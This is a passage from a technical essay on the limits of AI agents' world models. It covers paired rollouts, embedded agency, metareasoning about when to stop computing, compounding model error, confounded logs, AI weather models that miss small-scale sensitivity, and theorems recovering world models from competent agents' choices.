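Much of the error in the comparison comes from chance events unrelated to the act. For example, one batch of rollouts may contain more surges of visitors than the other. The agent can remove this source of error by running both options against the same surges, slow disks and other chance events, as Madapathi does to compute counterfactuals. Statisticians call this method common random numbers.

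Let q be the fraction of paired rollouts in which the two options end differently. The difference within a pair is then −1, 0 or 1, with an average of δ and a variance of q − δ². The number of pairs needed is

n = 7.85 × (q − δ²)/δ²

The saving is largest when the act only ever pushes the outcome one way, because then q equals δ. For an effect of 0.001, about 7,800 pairs replace 3.9 million separate rollouts per option, and the number of pairs needed grows as 1/δ instead of 1/δ². On the Galton board, if both balls get identical knocks from the pegs, they always land exactly one bin apart, so one pair is enough to measure the effect of moving the release point. With separate knocks and 10,000 rows of pegs, measuring that effect takes about 39,000 balls per option.

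The saving disappears when the act changes everything that follows. In a chaotic system, the act's physical change grows until two rollouts with the same chance events are no more alike than two picked at random. If p is near 0.5, q has by then risen to 0.5, and the formula again gives 3.9 million pairs. The method therefore helps only until roughly that point. It can also fail because of how the program draws random numbers. If one extra retry uses up the random number meant for the next visitor's arrival, every later event in that rollout changes. Giving each source of chance its own sequence of random numbers prevents this.

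Using the same chance events in both rollouts of a pair can increase the number of rollouts needed to detect an effect. At the first of the two companies with a movable database, the engineer moves it on the same days whatever the agent chose. Paired rollouts therefore always end in different cities, so q is 1, and detecting the effect after 20 days takes about 59,000 pairs, twice the number for separate rollouts. At the second company, where a coin toss occasionally picks the city afresh, it takes about 670 pairs. The odds are the same at both companies, so an agent at the first can get the right answer by simulating the second.

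### A model inside the world it models

A faster computer helps with all the difficulties described so far, but an agent is also part of the world it is trying to predict. In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant contrast two imaginary agents. Alexei plays a video game from the outside and can hold the entire game in his head. Emmy lives in the world she acts on, so she is smaller than it and can't store an accurate, detailed model of it.

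More memory doesn't let an agent perfectly model a world that includes the agent. An agent with N bits of memory can be in at most 2^N states. A world made up of that agent and one more bit has twice as many states as the agent, so the agent's model must treat some different worlds as the same. A perfect model would also have to include the agent, and therefore the model itself.

This undermines the usual theory of learning from evidence. A Bayesian agent starts with a collection of hypotheses about the world, gives each a probability, and shifts probability towards those that predict well. The theory's strongest guarantees assume that one of the hypotheses describes the true world exactly, but none of Emmy's can. Demski and Garrabrant write that without this assumption, the agent's beliefs may oscillate forever, its probabilities may be miscalibrated, and it may fail to identify causal structure.

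Coin tosses can produce the oscillation. Suppose an agent believes that a coin lands heads either one third or two thirds of the time, but the coin is actually fair. If the agent starts with even odds, then after h heads and t tails its odds in favor of two thirds are 2^(h − t). After 10,000 tosses, h and t typically differ by about 80, so the agent is almost certain of one hypothesis. After enough further tosses, it will be almost certain of the other.

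Under a standard scoring rule, the agent's predictions are still guaranteed to be worse in total than those of its best hypothesis by no more than a fixed amount, which depends on how much probability that hypothesis had at the start. That may be enough for forecasting what the agent will observe, but choosing an action also requires knowing what causes what, which this guarantee doesn't cover.

Emmy lacks facts, but Demski and Garrabrant point out that even an agent that knew the true physics and the starting conditions might be able to work out only roughly what follows from them. They call this logical uncertainty. A coding agent faces this even after reading every line of the three services, because the retry storm follows from the code but the agent has to do the computation to find it. Ordinary probability theory assumes that a reasoner already knows all the consequences of its beliefs,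 so it doesn't describe one that has worked out only some of them. Predictions can also change what they predict. In one of Demski and Garrabrant's examples, a construction crew reads a map of a road's future route and builds the road differently to prove the map wrong.

A related idea in machine learning is the big world hypothesis, which Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton put forward in 2024. On this view, the world is so much bigger than the agent that the agent may lack the capacity to learn the best fixed way of acting, and should keep adapting to whatever part of the world it is in now. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) argue in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* that this problem isn't specific to today's hardware. They represent the agent as a program running inside a larger computation, its environment, and prove that however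 large the agent is, there are patterns of behaviour it can't produce.

In Conway's Game of Life, predicting further ahead requires looking at a wider area. The game runs on a grid of black and white cells, and each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. Predicting a cell one step ahead requires looking at nine cells, two steps ahead requires 25, and k steps ahead requires (2k + 1)², which is 40,401 for 100 steps. The number of cells grows fairly slowly because nothing in the game travels faster than one cell per step. On a computer network, a message can reach almost any machine within a few steps, so the region that matters soon includes nearly the whole network.

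The proofs establish that every embedded agent's model is missing something, but not whether the missing part matters for a given decision. They therefore don't show that an embedded agent must choose badly. A thermostat, for example, is far smaller than the house but controls its temperature well.

### When to stop computing

An agent that can't compute everything needs a rule for when to stop. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) starts from the economist Herbert Simon's idea of bounded rationality, that real agents look for a course of action that is good enough. The paper treats budgets, requests for human help and decisions to stop as ways of allocating limited resources, and suggests judging a decision by the information and time the agent had when making it.

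The value of computation makes this more precise. Russell and Wefald, in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, score each step of a search by how much it can be expected to improve the final choice. If μᵢ is the agent's current estimate of the value of option i, and c is the cost of a computation, then

value of computation = E[highest μᵢ afterwards] − highest μᵢ now − c

A computation that can't change the agent's choice has no benefit, even if the agent would learn a lot from it. Hay and colleagues prove that an agent following the optimal stopping rule performs, on average, no more computations than the value of perfect information divided by c, the utility lost per computation.

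Suppose two versions of a configuration differ by 0.001 in their chance of causing a $1 million outage, both chances are near 0.5, and the agent has no idea which version is safer. Choosing the wrong version costs $1,000 on average, and a blind choice is wrong half the time, so knowing the answer is worth $500. If each rollout costs one cent, the agent should run no more than 50,000 on average. But an 80% chance of choosing correctly takes 708,000 separate rollouts in total, which cost $7,080. If the agent has to fix the number in advance, the best plan is about 200 rollouts per version. This costs $4 and raises its chance of choosing correctly from 50% to 50.8%, which is worth $8.

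The comparison costs far less if both versions are run with the same chance events and the difference between them can only change outcomes in one direction. The agent can then tell which version is safer from the first pair of rollouts that ends differently. This takes 1,000 pairs on average and costs $20. Whether a small effect is worth investigating therefore depends partly on the agent's method of computing it.

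The limit of 50,000 is an average, and an agent may sometimes be right to go far beyond it. Hay and colleagues describe an agent that must decide whether an option succeeds one third or two thirds of the time. Whenever its rollouts have produced equal numbers of successes and failures, the agent is exactly as uncertain as when it began. If it was worth starting, it is then worth continuing, however many rollouts the agent has already run. Very long runs are possible but exponentially unlikely.

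Finding the best stopping rule takes a lot of computation, so programs often use a shortcut and check only whether one more computation would be worth the time it takes. Russell and Wefald used a version of this to play the board game Othello, and soundly beat a standard search program while examining significantly fewer positions. They also showed that the shortcut's assumption doesn't hold in general. Hay and colleagues prove that whenever the shortcut continues, the best rule does too, but that the shortcut tends to stop too early, since changing a decision often takes several computations. This is a particular problem with causal chains. The first two links down from the retry edit look harmless, so checking either one wouldn't change the agent's decision, and the agent may stop just before the link that would.

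The agent also has to spend time deciding how long to think. *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning* (Horvitz and Breese, 1990) studies how to divide a fixed amount of time between planning the computation and doing it. *Learning to select computations* (Callaway, Gul and colleagues, 2017) calls the optimal selection intractable and instead trains a program to approximate it. In principle, the agent could also consider how long to spend deciding how long to think, and so on without end. In *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, Thorstad (2022) observes that the computation needed to solve each level grows rapidly while the benefits of going higher soon diminish, which gives an agent a practical reason to stop after a level or two. He also insists on judging the levels separately, so an agent can be reasonable in deciding not to look further and still make a bad edit as a result.

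In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian avoid the regress by optimising the agent's program rather than its individual decisions. A program that eventually finds the perfect chess move is little use if it takes 10^50 times too long. They call a program bounded-optimal if it does best in a given environment among all the programs that can run on a given machine, counting the time it spends computing. Such a program needn't justify each decision as it makes it. For a coding agent, the best program might contain a flat rule against adding retries at more than one layer, because agents with that rule do better overall than agents that try to simulate every change.

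But "best" depends on the environment, so somebody has to know what the environment is like. This problem is worse for the value of computation, because the agent calculates it with its own world model. If that model leaves out the load on the database, every rollout shows the edit to be safe, the calculated value of running more falls to zero, and the agent stops with full confidence. Even unlimited rollouts would miss the problem, because they would all use the same model. Liu (1999), in *Rational Metareasoning, Chapter 3*, a summary of part of a book by Russell and Wefald, lists among the theory's assumptions that the agent knows the outcome of each external action and is unsure only of its value. That assumption is false when an action has effects that the model leaves out.

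Having a designer choose the program helps when the designer's model is broader than the agent's, as an experienced engineer's may be. But it doesn't solve the problem in general, because designers are also smaller than the world. Demski and Garrabrant criticize an earlier theory of embedded intelligence for this reason, since it relies on a sort of super-intelligent designer who looks at reality from outside.

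The agent can partly address this by estimating how often its model leaves out something important, even if it doesn't know what. If two of the company's last 400 changes to shared defaults caused million-dollar outages that nobody had predicted, the average unforeseen cost is $5,000 per change. That would justify spending something on reading the other services' code or trying the edit on one server, even when the agent's own rollouts show no danger. The estimate is rough, because with only two events the true rate could plausibly be from 0.06% to 1.8%. It also counts only the outages that somebody traced to a change.

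## How errors in a model shorten its reach

A world model that includes everything important can still be slightly wrong about each step. Its rollouts then drift from what would really happen, and the drift usually grows with the number of steps. Beyond some number of steps, called the model's horizon, its predictions no longer help the agent choose between actions.

### How errors add up

The error of a single step can be measured as the total variation distance between the model's probabilities for the next state and the true probabilities. Let ε be the largest such error in any state. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026), a paper on world models for machine-learning agents, proves that after h steps the model's probabilities differ from the true ones by at most hε. Each step adds at most ε of new error, and existing error can't grow, because total variation distance never increases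 along a Markov chain.

Suppose the agent earns a reward between 0 and 1 at each of H steps. An error of hε in the odds can change the expected reward at step h by at most hε, so the total error is at most

ε × (0 + 1 + 2 + … + (H − 1)) = εH(H − 1)/2

With ε = 0.01 and 50 steps, this is 12.25 out of a possible 50. With 100 steps it is 49.5 out of 100, so doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the error.

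This sum overstates the error, because a rollout that has already gone wrong can't go wrong again. In *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, Lobel and Parr (2024) track the overlap between the model's probabilities and the real ones, which is at least (1 − ε)^h after h steps. For 50 steps, this lowers the bound on the total error from 12.25 to 10.5. A system with two states shows that no smaller bound would cover every case. The real system stays in the good state forever and earns 1 at each step. The model includes a 1% chance per step of falling into a bad state, which earns nothing and can't be left. After 50 steps, the model gives the system only a 60% chance of still being in the good state.

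That example is a worst case because all the errors point the same way, nothing ever corrects them, and each one loses the full reward. In most systems, errors do less damage. For example, the database that moves between London and Dublin has a 10% chance of moving each day. If the agent's model puts the chance at 11% for leaving London and 9% for leaving Dublin, it is again off by 0.01 at every step, but the moves back and forth keep erasing old errors, so its forecast is never wrong by more than five percentage points. If each day in London is worth 1, the total error over 50 days is 2.25.

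The bound is also too optimistic in one respect, because it assumes that the agent knows its model's largest error in any state, but the agent can usually measure only the average error on its logs. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a version of the bound for this situation, with an extra term for how far the agent's behaviour differs from the behaviour that produced the logs. An agent that tries something new may reach states that the logs hardly cover, where its model's error could be much larger than the measured average.

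### From wrong forecasts to wrong choices

To choose well, an agent only has to rank its options correctly. If its estimate of each option's value is off by at most e, it is certain to pick the best one if that option beats the next by more than 2e. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* applies this rule to tasks with a single reward between 0 and 1 at the end. With a model error per step of ε = 0.01 and 50 steps, e can be as large as 0.5. The rule then only covers options whose values differ by more than 1, which is impossible when rewards lie between 0 and 1. To guarantee the right choice between options that differ by 0.001, the error per step would have to be below 0.00001.

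An agent without this guarantee may still choose correctly, because errors that affect both forecasts equally cancel out. After 20 days, the faulty model of the database underestimates the chance of London by 4.9 percentage points, whichever city the database started in. The agent's choice of starting city changes that chance by 1.2 points, and the model estimates this difference exactly. So a model can estimate the effect of an action more accurately than it forecasts the outcome. A model that forecasts outcomes well but estimates effects badly is more dangerous for an agent, because forecasts are much easier to check than effects.

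### Why looking less far ahead can help

Nan Jiang and colleagues showed in 2015 that an agent with an inaccurate model can sometimes choose better actions by planning over a shorter horizon than the one used to judge its results. They compared planning over a long horizon to overfitting, since a longer horizon lets more policies look good only because of errors in the model.

Suppose one option is better than another by 1 unit on the first day, and this advantage shrinks to 0.8 of its previous size each day. The model's estimate of each day's advantage has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1, independent of the other days. The agent adds up the estimates for some number of days and picks the option that comes out ahead:

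| Days counted | Chance of picking the better option |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 84% |
| 6 | 93% |
| 20 | 87% |
| 50 | 76% |

The first few days add more information than error. Later days add as much error but hardly any information, so an agent that counts all 50 days does worse than one that counts only the first. Similarly, *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* says some studies use rollouts of fewer than ten steps because error grows quadratically.

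This works in the example because the advantage is largest at the start. The retry edit's benefits come immediately, but an outage might come a year later. A six-day horizon would exclude nearly all the harm, and better short-term predictions would only make an agent more confident in making the edit.

An agent can avoid compounding errors without ignoring later consequences by predicting the final result directly instead of simulating each step. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* shows that if such a prediction is off by at most w for every option, the agent loses at most 2w by following it, however many steps the task takes. But w may be large when the result is distant, and training the model requires records of how earlier attempts turned out. A company that has a retry storm once every two years may have one such record or none.

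### What follows an action and what the action causes

A model can match its training data perfectly and still be wrong about what actions do. In service logs, for example, restarts often precede outages because operators restart a service when trouble begins, and sometimes the restart doesn't fix the problem. A model trained on these logs could wrongly predict that restarting a healthy service will cause an outage.

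Suppose the logs cover 10,000 hours. The service was in trouble for 500 of them. The operators knew this from customers' complaints, but the logs don't record it. They restarted the service in 400 of those hours and made another 95 routine restarts in quiet hours. Outages followed only the troubled hours, occurring after 30% of those with a restart and 50% of those without one.

| | Outage rate in the logs | Outage rate if the agent did this every hour |
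| --- | --- | --- |
| Restart | 24% | 1.5% |
| No restart | 0.5% | 2.5% |

Restarting lowers the risk of an outage by one percentage point, but in the logs an outage is 46 times as likely after a restart as without one. An agent that plans with a model fitted to these logs will avoid restarts. Ten times as many logs would make the misleading figures more precise but would not correct them.

*When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* (Song and Cai, 2027) proves a general version of this. When something hidden influences both the action and the outcome, even the model that best fits unlimited logs can mispredict the results of the agent's own actions. Its mean squared error is at least the average squared gap between its prediction and the true average outcome under the intervention. Song and Cai also calculate that, in systems with linear effects, each link in the causal chain multiplies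 the error by the link's strength. Errors that arrive by different paths add up, so the total can grow, shrink or cancel out. In a system with feedback, errors stay bounded if the feedback is weak enough but can otherwise grow without limit.

Song and Cai used a simulated system to test how a hidden cause affects a model's predictions. With no hidden cause, a model trained on observed sequences had a mean squared error of 0.043, against 0.040 for a model given the true causal structure. With the strongest hidden cause tested, the trained model's error rose to 16.3, while the other model's stayed at about 0.040. The gap between the two models also widened from 1.3 to 4.8 as rollouts got longer. The effect of depth was less clear, since the gap was 3.4 in a system one link deep, 3.3 at six links and 4.2 at eight. Because Song and Cai built the hidden cause into the simulation, the results show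 how bad the problem can get but not how common it is.

The proposed remedy is to infer causal links from records of the agent's actions and how other parts of the system responded. The method treats each recorded action as an intervention and looks for responses that repeatedly follow it in the same direction and after a similar delay. The restarts could well pass this test, because outages repeatedly follow them. Using the records this way is safe only if nothing hidden influences when the agent acts, as when it restarts a service at randomly chosen times.

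### Weather models that miss small disturbances

A model that forecasts well can still be wrong about effects because of hidden causes or missing detail. The best evidence that missing detail can cause this comes from AI weather models, which are neural networks trained on about 40 years of reconstructed past weather. Such a network takes the current state of the atmosphere, predicts the state some hours later, often 6 to 24, and then uses that prediction as its next starting point. The best of them outperform physics-based models on many measures and need far less computing.

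In 2023, Tobias Selz and George Craig tested how one of these models, Pangu-Weather, responds to tiny disturbances. According to Vonich and Hakim's summary, errors doubled about once a day, much as in physics-based models, but the model lacked the far more rapid growth expected at small scales. In Lorenz's 1969 model, this rapid growth limits forecasts. Selz and Craig later found that other AI weather models with very different designs also lack it.

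In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause by starting each model from many nearly identical states and measuring how quickly the forecasts spread apart. In physics-based models, the smallest disturbances grew by orders of magnitude within a day or two and began to catch up with larger ones. The AI models were still chaotic, since small differences grew in them too, but disturbances of every size grew at the same moderate rate.

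The paper attributes this to coarse-graining, which means dropping small or fast details and keeping only large or slow quantities. Weather records are always coarse-grained, so the paper includes a cleaner test on the two-scale Lorenz 96 system, a set of equations with eight slow variables that stand for large-scale weather, each linked to 32 fast ones. The researchers simulated ten million time steps and trained six forecasting networks with the same architecture and error measure. Three networks received only the slow variables and three received all 264 variables. In each group, one network predicted 1 time step ahead, one 5 and one 10.

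| | Growth rate of tiny differences in the slow variables | Average error of one prediction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True system | 21.9 | – |
| All variables, 1 step | 26.8 | 0.038 |
| Slow variables only, 1 step | 3.05 | 0.0056 |
| Slow variables only, 10 steps | 2.81 | 0.048 |

The rates are per unit of model time, which represents about five days of weather. Tiny differences double in less than four hours in the true system and in about 30 hours in the coarsest network. In the time that network takes to double a tiny difference, the true system multiplies it by about 200, as long as the difference stays small.

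The network with complete data got the sensitivity roughly right, but its forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times less accurate than those of the coarsest network. Hassanzadeh and colleagues explain that a coarse network learns the average influence of the fast variables without following them, and so avoids the rapid error growth they cause.

This may not fully explain the sevenfold loss. For the same time step, the networks with all the variables made errors six to seven times larger in a single prediction of the slow variables, before errors could grow. In principle they could have ignored the fast variables, so they had probably learned a harder task less well. The result on sensitivity is firmer, because the growth rate stayed near 3 even in the slow-variable network that predicted one step at a time. The missing variables must therefore account for most of the difference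 in sensitivity.

On real weather, a network trained to run backwards predicted the past with useful skill for 6.5 days, compared with 9.1 days for its forward counterpart. Running a detailed physical model backwards should fail almost at once, because friction and mixing erase small differences as time moves forward, and reversing them makes tiny errors grow rapidly. The backward networks for the Lorenz system did fail this way when they were trained on complete data. Networks trained on coarse data therefore seem to learn dynamics that are smoother and more reversible than the real ones.

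Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested a full weather model, Pangu-Weather, by running its four published versions, which predict 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours ahead. The 24-hour version had useful skill for 9.3 days, and small disturbances in it showed no early burst of growth. The 1-hour version had useful skill for only 2.0 days, but small disturbances in it grew rapidly, roughly as they do in a physics-based model.

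Compounding error could explain much of that loss of skill. The 24-hour version reaches 9.3 days in about nine steps, while the 1-hour version needs 48 steps to reach two days. Some of the rapid growth is also suspect, because the 1-hour version becomes unstable near the poles and produces too much variation at the smallest scales. The paper's main measurements leave out the polar regions, and it doesn't claim to have reproduced the real butterfly effect. The Pangu-Weather results fit the paper's explanation, but most of the support for it comes from the Lorenz system.

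In *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026) compared a physics-based system with four newer AI models that produce a range of possible forecasts instead of a single one. They concluded that the AI models have difficulty reproducing the rapid early growth in the spread between forecasts. The evidence is clearest for one model, NeuralGCM. At scales of about 400 km, its forecasts began with less than a tenth of the physics-based system's spread, by the study's measure, and their spread did not reach the same level. The other three models started with about as much spread as the physics-based system, whose spread was already at its maximum, so they could not show growth at that scale. The study used only one start date, in June 2021.

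Vonich and Hakim suggest that the missing burst may not be a defect. When they tuned the starting conditions for another AI model, GraphCast, its forecasts had useful skill for 27.5 days and statistically detectable skill for 33. They argue that if small-scale errors quickly ruined large-scale forecasts, no starting conditions should work for that long, so small scales may influence large ones only weakly. But part of the tuning probably compensated for GraphCast's errors, because the same starting conditions reduced Pangu-Weather's error after four days by only 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast. The real atmosphere's sensitivity remains disputed, but the Lorenz system's is known, and the coarse networks clearly fail to reproduce it.

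### What this suggests about agents

None of the weather experiments involved an agent or a choice between actions, so applying their results to agents is an inference. They suggest that a world model can predict the world well and still give nearly the same forecast for two options that differ by a small act, even when the act matters.

Ordinary training rewards a model very little for learning such differences. Suppose an edit doubles the yearly chance of a long outage from 1% to 2%, and half the examples in the training data include the edit. A model that always predicts 1.5%, with or without the edit, has a mean squared error only 0.17% higher than that of a model that predicts the correct chances, because nearly all of the error comes from the unpredictability of outages. The two models would be almost impossible to tell apart on a forecasting test.

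The analogy with weather is imperfect because the disturbances in those experiments were random noise, while an agent's act can be a distinct event that its model represents, such as a changed line in a file. And ignoring a small disturbance is correct if it changes which storms occur but not how likely storms are.

Coarse-graining becomes a problem when an action changes the average behavior of the details the model leaves out. A model trained on hourly traffic from a period when services never retried failed calls could forecast outages well without representing individual calls, because it would have learned the average effect of failed calls under that default. The retry edit changes that average, and the model's data doesn't show how. Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite a similar result from climate research, in which simple models trained on data with missing variables failed to reproduce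 how a system responds to a change imposed from outside. This is more worrying for an agent than the missing butterfly effect, because each of its actions is such a change.

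## What success at tasks proves about an agent's world model

Forecasting tests can miss a model's errors about effects. Success at tasks looks like better evidence, since an agent that keeps reaching its goals must know something about what its actions do. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a formal version of this claim. Anyone who can watch a competent agent choose between enough goals can work out, to within a known error, the probabilities that govern its world.

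### Goals, depth and failure rate

The theorem concerns a simple world with a finite number of states. At each step, the agent sees which state the world is in and takes one of at least two actions. P is the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. These probabilities never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other through some sequence of actions. A world model here is a set of estimates of all these probabilities.

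A goal is a sequence of sub-goals. Each requires the agent to reach some state or take some action now, at the next step or eventually. The number of sub-goals is the goal's depth, n. A goal can also allow alternatives. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot can meet its goal either by repairing a machine through a series of steps or by finding an engineer and reporting the fault.

The agent's failure rate δ is relative to the best possible agent. If δ is 0.1 and the best possible agent would reach a goal 60% of the time, this agent reaches it at least 54% of the time. The theorem assumes this bound holds for every goal of depth up to n.

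### Reading a probability off the agent's choices

Suppose an observer wants to know P, the chance that restarting a faulty service fixes it. The observer gives the agent an either-or goal with 50 restarts, each made when the service is faulty. The agent must either press button A first and then have at most k restarts succeed, or press button B first and then have more than k succeed. The agent can't influence how many restarts succeed, so its choice of button is effectively a bet on that number. The goal has a depth of 101, with one sub-goal for the button and two for each restart.

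If P is 0.3, about 15 of the 50 restarts will succeed, so the agent should press B when k is 5 and A when k is 25. The observer raises k from 0, notes the value k* at which the agent first presses A, and estimates P as k*/50. The best possible agent switches at 15, which gives an estimate of exactly 0.3.

A slightly worse agent may switch too early or too late, because near the switching point the two bets are almost equally good. With δ = 0.1, it can choose the worse bet only if that bet has at least 0.9 times the chance of the better one. The two chances add up to 1, so the worse bet must have a chance of at least 0.9/1.9, or 47%. Chebyshev's inequality, a standard limit on how often a random count falls far from its average, then limits how far k* can be from 50P. In terms of goal depth, the result is

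|estimate − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P)/((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Even a poor agent reveals a lot about its world model if its goals are deep enough. An agent with a failure rate of 0.9 on goals of depth 901 reveals its model as accurately as an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 on goals of depth 101.

### Rare outcomes

The permitted error shrinks as P gets smaller, but more slowly than P does. The second column below gives the permitted error for n = 101 and δ = 0.1. The third gives the goal depth needed, with the same δ, to reduce the permitted error to a tenth of P.

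| True probability | Permitted error | Depth needed for an error of P/10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.075 | 223 |
| 0.1 | 0.045 | 2,001 |
| 0.01 | 0.015 | 22,001 |
| 0.001 | 0.005 | about 222,000 |

For an outcome with a 1% chance, the permitted error is larger than 1%. An agent that believes the outcome is impossible would pass all the 50-attempt tests. The outcome has a 61% chance of never occurring in 50 attempts, so "at most k" is the right bet for every k, and the mistaken agent makes that bet too. Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent with a limited horizon or a nonzero failure rate may not need to learn some low-probability transitions.

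Read literally, though, the theorem's assumption is more demanding than these tests. It also covers goals that even the best possible agent would nearly always fail to achieve. For example, the agent might have to choose between trying to get a 1% outcome once and trying to get seven heads in a row from a fair coin, which has a 0.8% chance. An agent with δ = 0.1 would have to choose the 1% outcome, and it couldn't if it treated that outcome as impossible. But test designers have little reason to include a task with a best possible success rate of 1%, so an agent that is competent in the ordinary sense may have no usable estimate of rare consequences.

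Reaching a deep goal doesn't show that an agent can predict far down a causal chain. The test with depth 101, for example, checks a single link 50 times. Agents can reach deep goals with a rough model because they see the result of each step and can correct course. To foresee a side effect, an agent has to predict many steps ahead without seeing any results along the way. If the predicted probabilities for each step are off by 0.075, Lobel and Parr's bound guarantees only a 2% overlap between the predicted and true probabilities after 50 steps.

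### Agents that look one step ahead

The paper's second theorem is about agents that are optimal only for immediate outcomes, meaning goals that the next state either satisfies or doesn't. The choices of such an agent provide no information about any single transition probability, which could still have any value from 0 to 1.

The proof is short. To be optimal, the agent only needs a list of the best action for each state and each set of target states. The same list would be optimal in a world where every action has the same chance of reaching the target, whatever that chance is.

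The list shows that no other action is more likely to hit the target, and the agent needs only that ranking to make an immediate choice. A ranking isn't enough for longer plans, where the agent may have to weigh a likely small gain against an unlikely large loss. If a coding agent always picks the edit most likely to pass the next test run, its success doesn't show that it knows the probability of any outcome, including an outage next month. The agent may still know these probabilities, since the theorem only rules out proving it from such choices.

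### The experiment

Richens and colleagues tried the method in a randomly generated world with 20 states and five actions. Their agents learned a model from between 500 and 10,000 random steps and then used it to plan. A simplified version of the recovery method, which used only the agents' choices, produced these average errors:

| Random steps of experience | Goals up to depth 10 | Up to depth 50 | Up to depth 600 |
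| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 4,000 | 0.088 | 0.054 | 0.049 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Deeper goals reduced the error up to a point, after which the remaining error presumably came from the agents' own models. The agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantees about them, and it's encouraging that the method still worked on average. But the researchers had built these agents to learn a model and plan with it, so the experiment shows that the method can extract an existing model. It doesn't test whether agents that weren't built to learn a model acquire one anyway. The average error is also a poor guide to errors on rare transitions.

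### Relaxing the assumptions about the agent

Few agents can keep their failure rate under the same limit on every goal. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that an agent that isn't optimal will exceed any fixed failure rate below 1 on some sufficiently deep goal, at least if it follows fixed rules based only on the goal and the present state. For example, if an agent is 1% less likely than the best possible agent to complete a sub-goal, and a goal repeats that sub-goal 230 times, the agent succeeds less than a tenth as often as the best one. This weakens the claim that a poor agent must have an accurate model if its goals are deep enough, since such an agent can't stay under a fixed failure rate at every depth.

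One proposed method certifies a single transition at a time, using only goals that depend on that transition. When the failure rate is small, the permitted error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n. In experiments with n = 100, the average bound was 0.67 percentage points, compared with 5.31 under the 2025 theorem. However, certification requires the true probability or a good estimate of it, so an auditor certifying that an agent knows how often an edit causes outages would already have to know at least roughly how often it does.

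*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) replaces the worst-case failure rate with an average over the test goals and allows agents that choose at random. The guarantee then covers only the average error over all transitions, so estimates for a few rare transitions could still be badly wrong.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) keeps the worst-case rate but also allows random choices, provided that δ is below one half. At one half, an agent could toss a fair coin for every either-or goal, and its choices would reveal nothing about its world model. The error bound is looser than for agents that don't randomise. With 50 attempts and δ = 0.1, it permits an error of 0.12 when P is 0.5. When P is 0.01, it permits an error of 0.049, nearly five times P.

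Cifuentes also proves that the same bound holds when the agent sees only part of the world, or even when every state looks the same to it. The bound still holds because the test goals have no time limit. An agent that moves at random will eventually make all 50 attempts, so it only needs to know which bet to make at the start, and it can achieve a goal without knowing that it has.

The proof also assumes that goals refer to the true states of the world. If goals refer only to what the agent observes, an optimal agent may not need to know the underlying probabilities. Nayebi likewise notes that different hidden dynamics can produce identical observable behaviour. A coding agent that tries to turn a dashboard green has a goal closer to this observation-based kind, so the extension gives little reason to think that the agent knows what is happening in the system behind the dashboard.

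### When the environment changes

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves an earlier theorem about agents that must cope with a changed environment instead of a new goal. The agent sees some features of its situation and makes one decision. Someone then changes the environment, for example by fixing a variable or shifting its values, and the agent has to choose well again, knowing what has changed. If it does this for a large enough set of changes, its choices determine an approximate causal model of the environment, including which variables affect which.

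The proof again works by finding the point at which the agent's decision switches, this time by mixing different interventions in varying proportions. The recovered model is exact if the agent is optimal. When the agent is only nearly optimal, the model may lack weak causal links, and its errors grow in proportion to the agent's regret, the expected payoff the agent loses by not being optimal.

Adapting to changes in the world requires more knowledge than pursuing new goals in an unchanged one. Suppose a database's load and response time change together within each second. An agent could know the odds of every combination after each of its actions without knowing whether high load causes slow responses or the reverse. It could still plan for any goal. But if an engineer adds a cache that reduces the load directly, the agent can't tell whether response times will improve.

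The 2024 theorem covers only tasks in which the agent's decision doesn't affect the part of the environment that determines its payoff. Predicting outages from logs is such a task, but making the retry edit isn't. The 2025 theorem covers actions that change the world. When taking an action amounts to an intervention, the probabilities this theorem recovers are the P(y | do(x)) that an agent needs. Nayebi shows that these probabilities aren't generally enough to answer counterfactual questions, such as whether the agent's original choice of city still made a difference at the two companies with a movable database.

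### Irreversible harm and untested effects

The 2025 proof assumes that the agent can always get back to where it was, because the proof relies on repeated attempts. Suppose an action has a chance P of deleting the only copy of a company's data, after which the agent can't try again. "At least one deletion in 50 attempts" can then come true only if the first 49 attempts are harmless and the last one isn't. The chance of that is P(1 − P)⁴⁹, compared with (1 − P)⁵⁰ for no deletions. "No deletions" is more likely whenever P is below one half, so an agent that thinks deletion is impossible and an agent that puts the chance at 40% will make the same choice. Raising k reveals nothing further, because two or more deletions are impossible.

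The proof assumes that the agent can always return to earlier states. Nayebi defends this assumption as excluding worlds with permanently isolated regions, not realistic control problems. But a software agent that sends a message or deletes a backup may be unable to return to an earlier state. The proof then doesn't apply, though the agent may still understand what its actions do. An observer could let the agent make its attempts on disposable copies of the data, but the result would apply to the real system only if the copies behaved like it.

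The other assumptions are also a problem. A company's software changes every week, so a probability that the agent revealed last month may be out of date. And although a system of 30 yes/no variables is finite, it has about 10¹⁸ pairs of states for each action. No observer could test them all, and an agent smaller than its world couldn't store them separately.

Observers have to choose which goals to test, and they can draw conclusions only about what those goals depend on. Nayebi points out that no theorem of this kind can prove that an agent must distinguish between two states if no tested goal depends on the difference. The 2024 theorem is similarly limited because it recovers only variables that influence the payoff. Lu and colleagues add that an agent can succeed at a task even if its model of dynamics irrelevant to that task is completely wrong.

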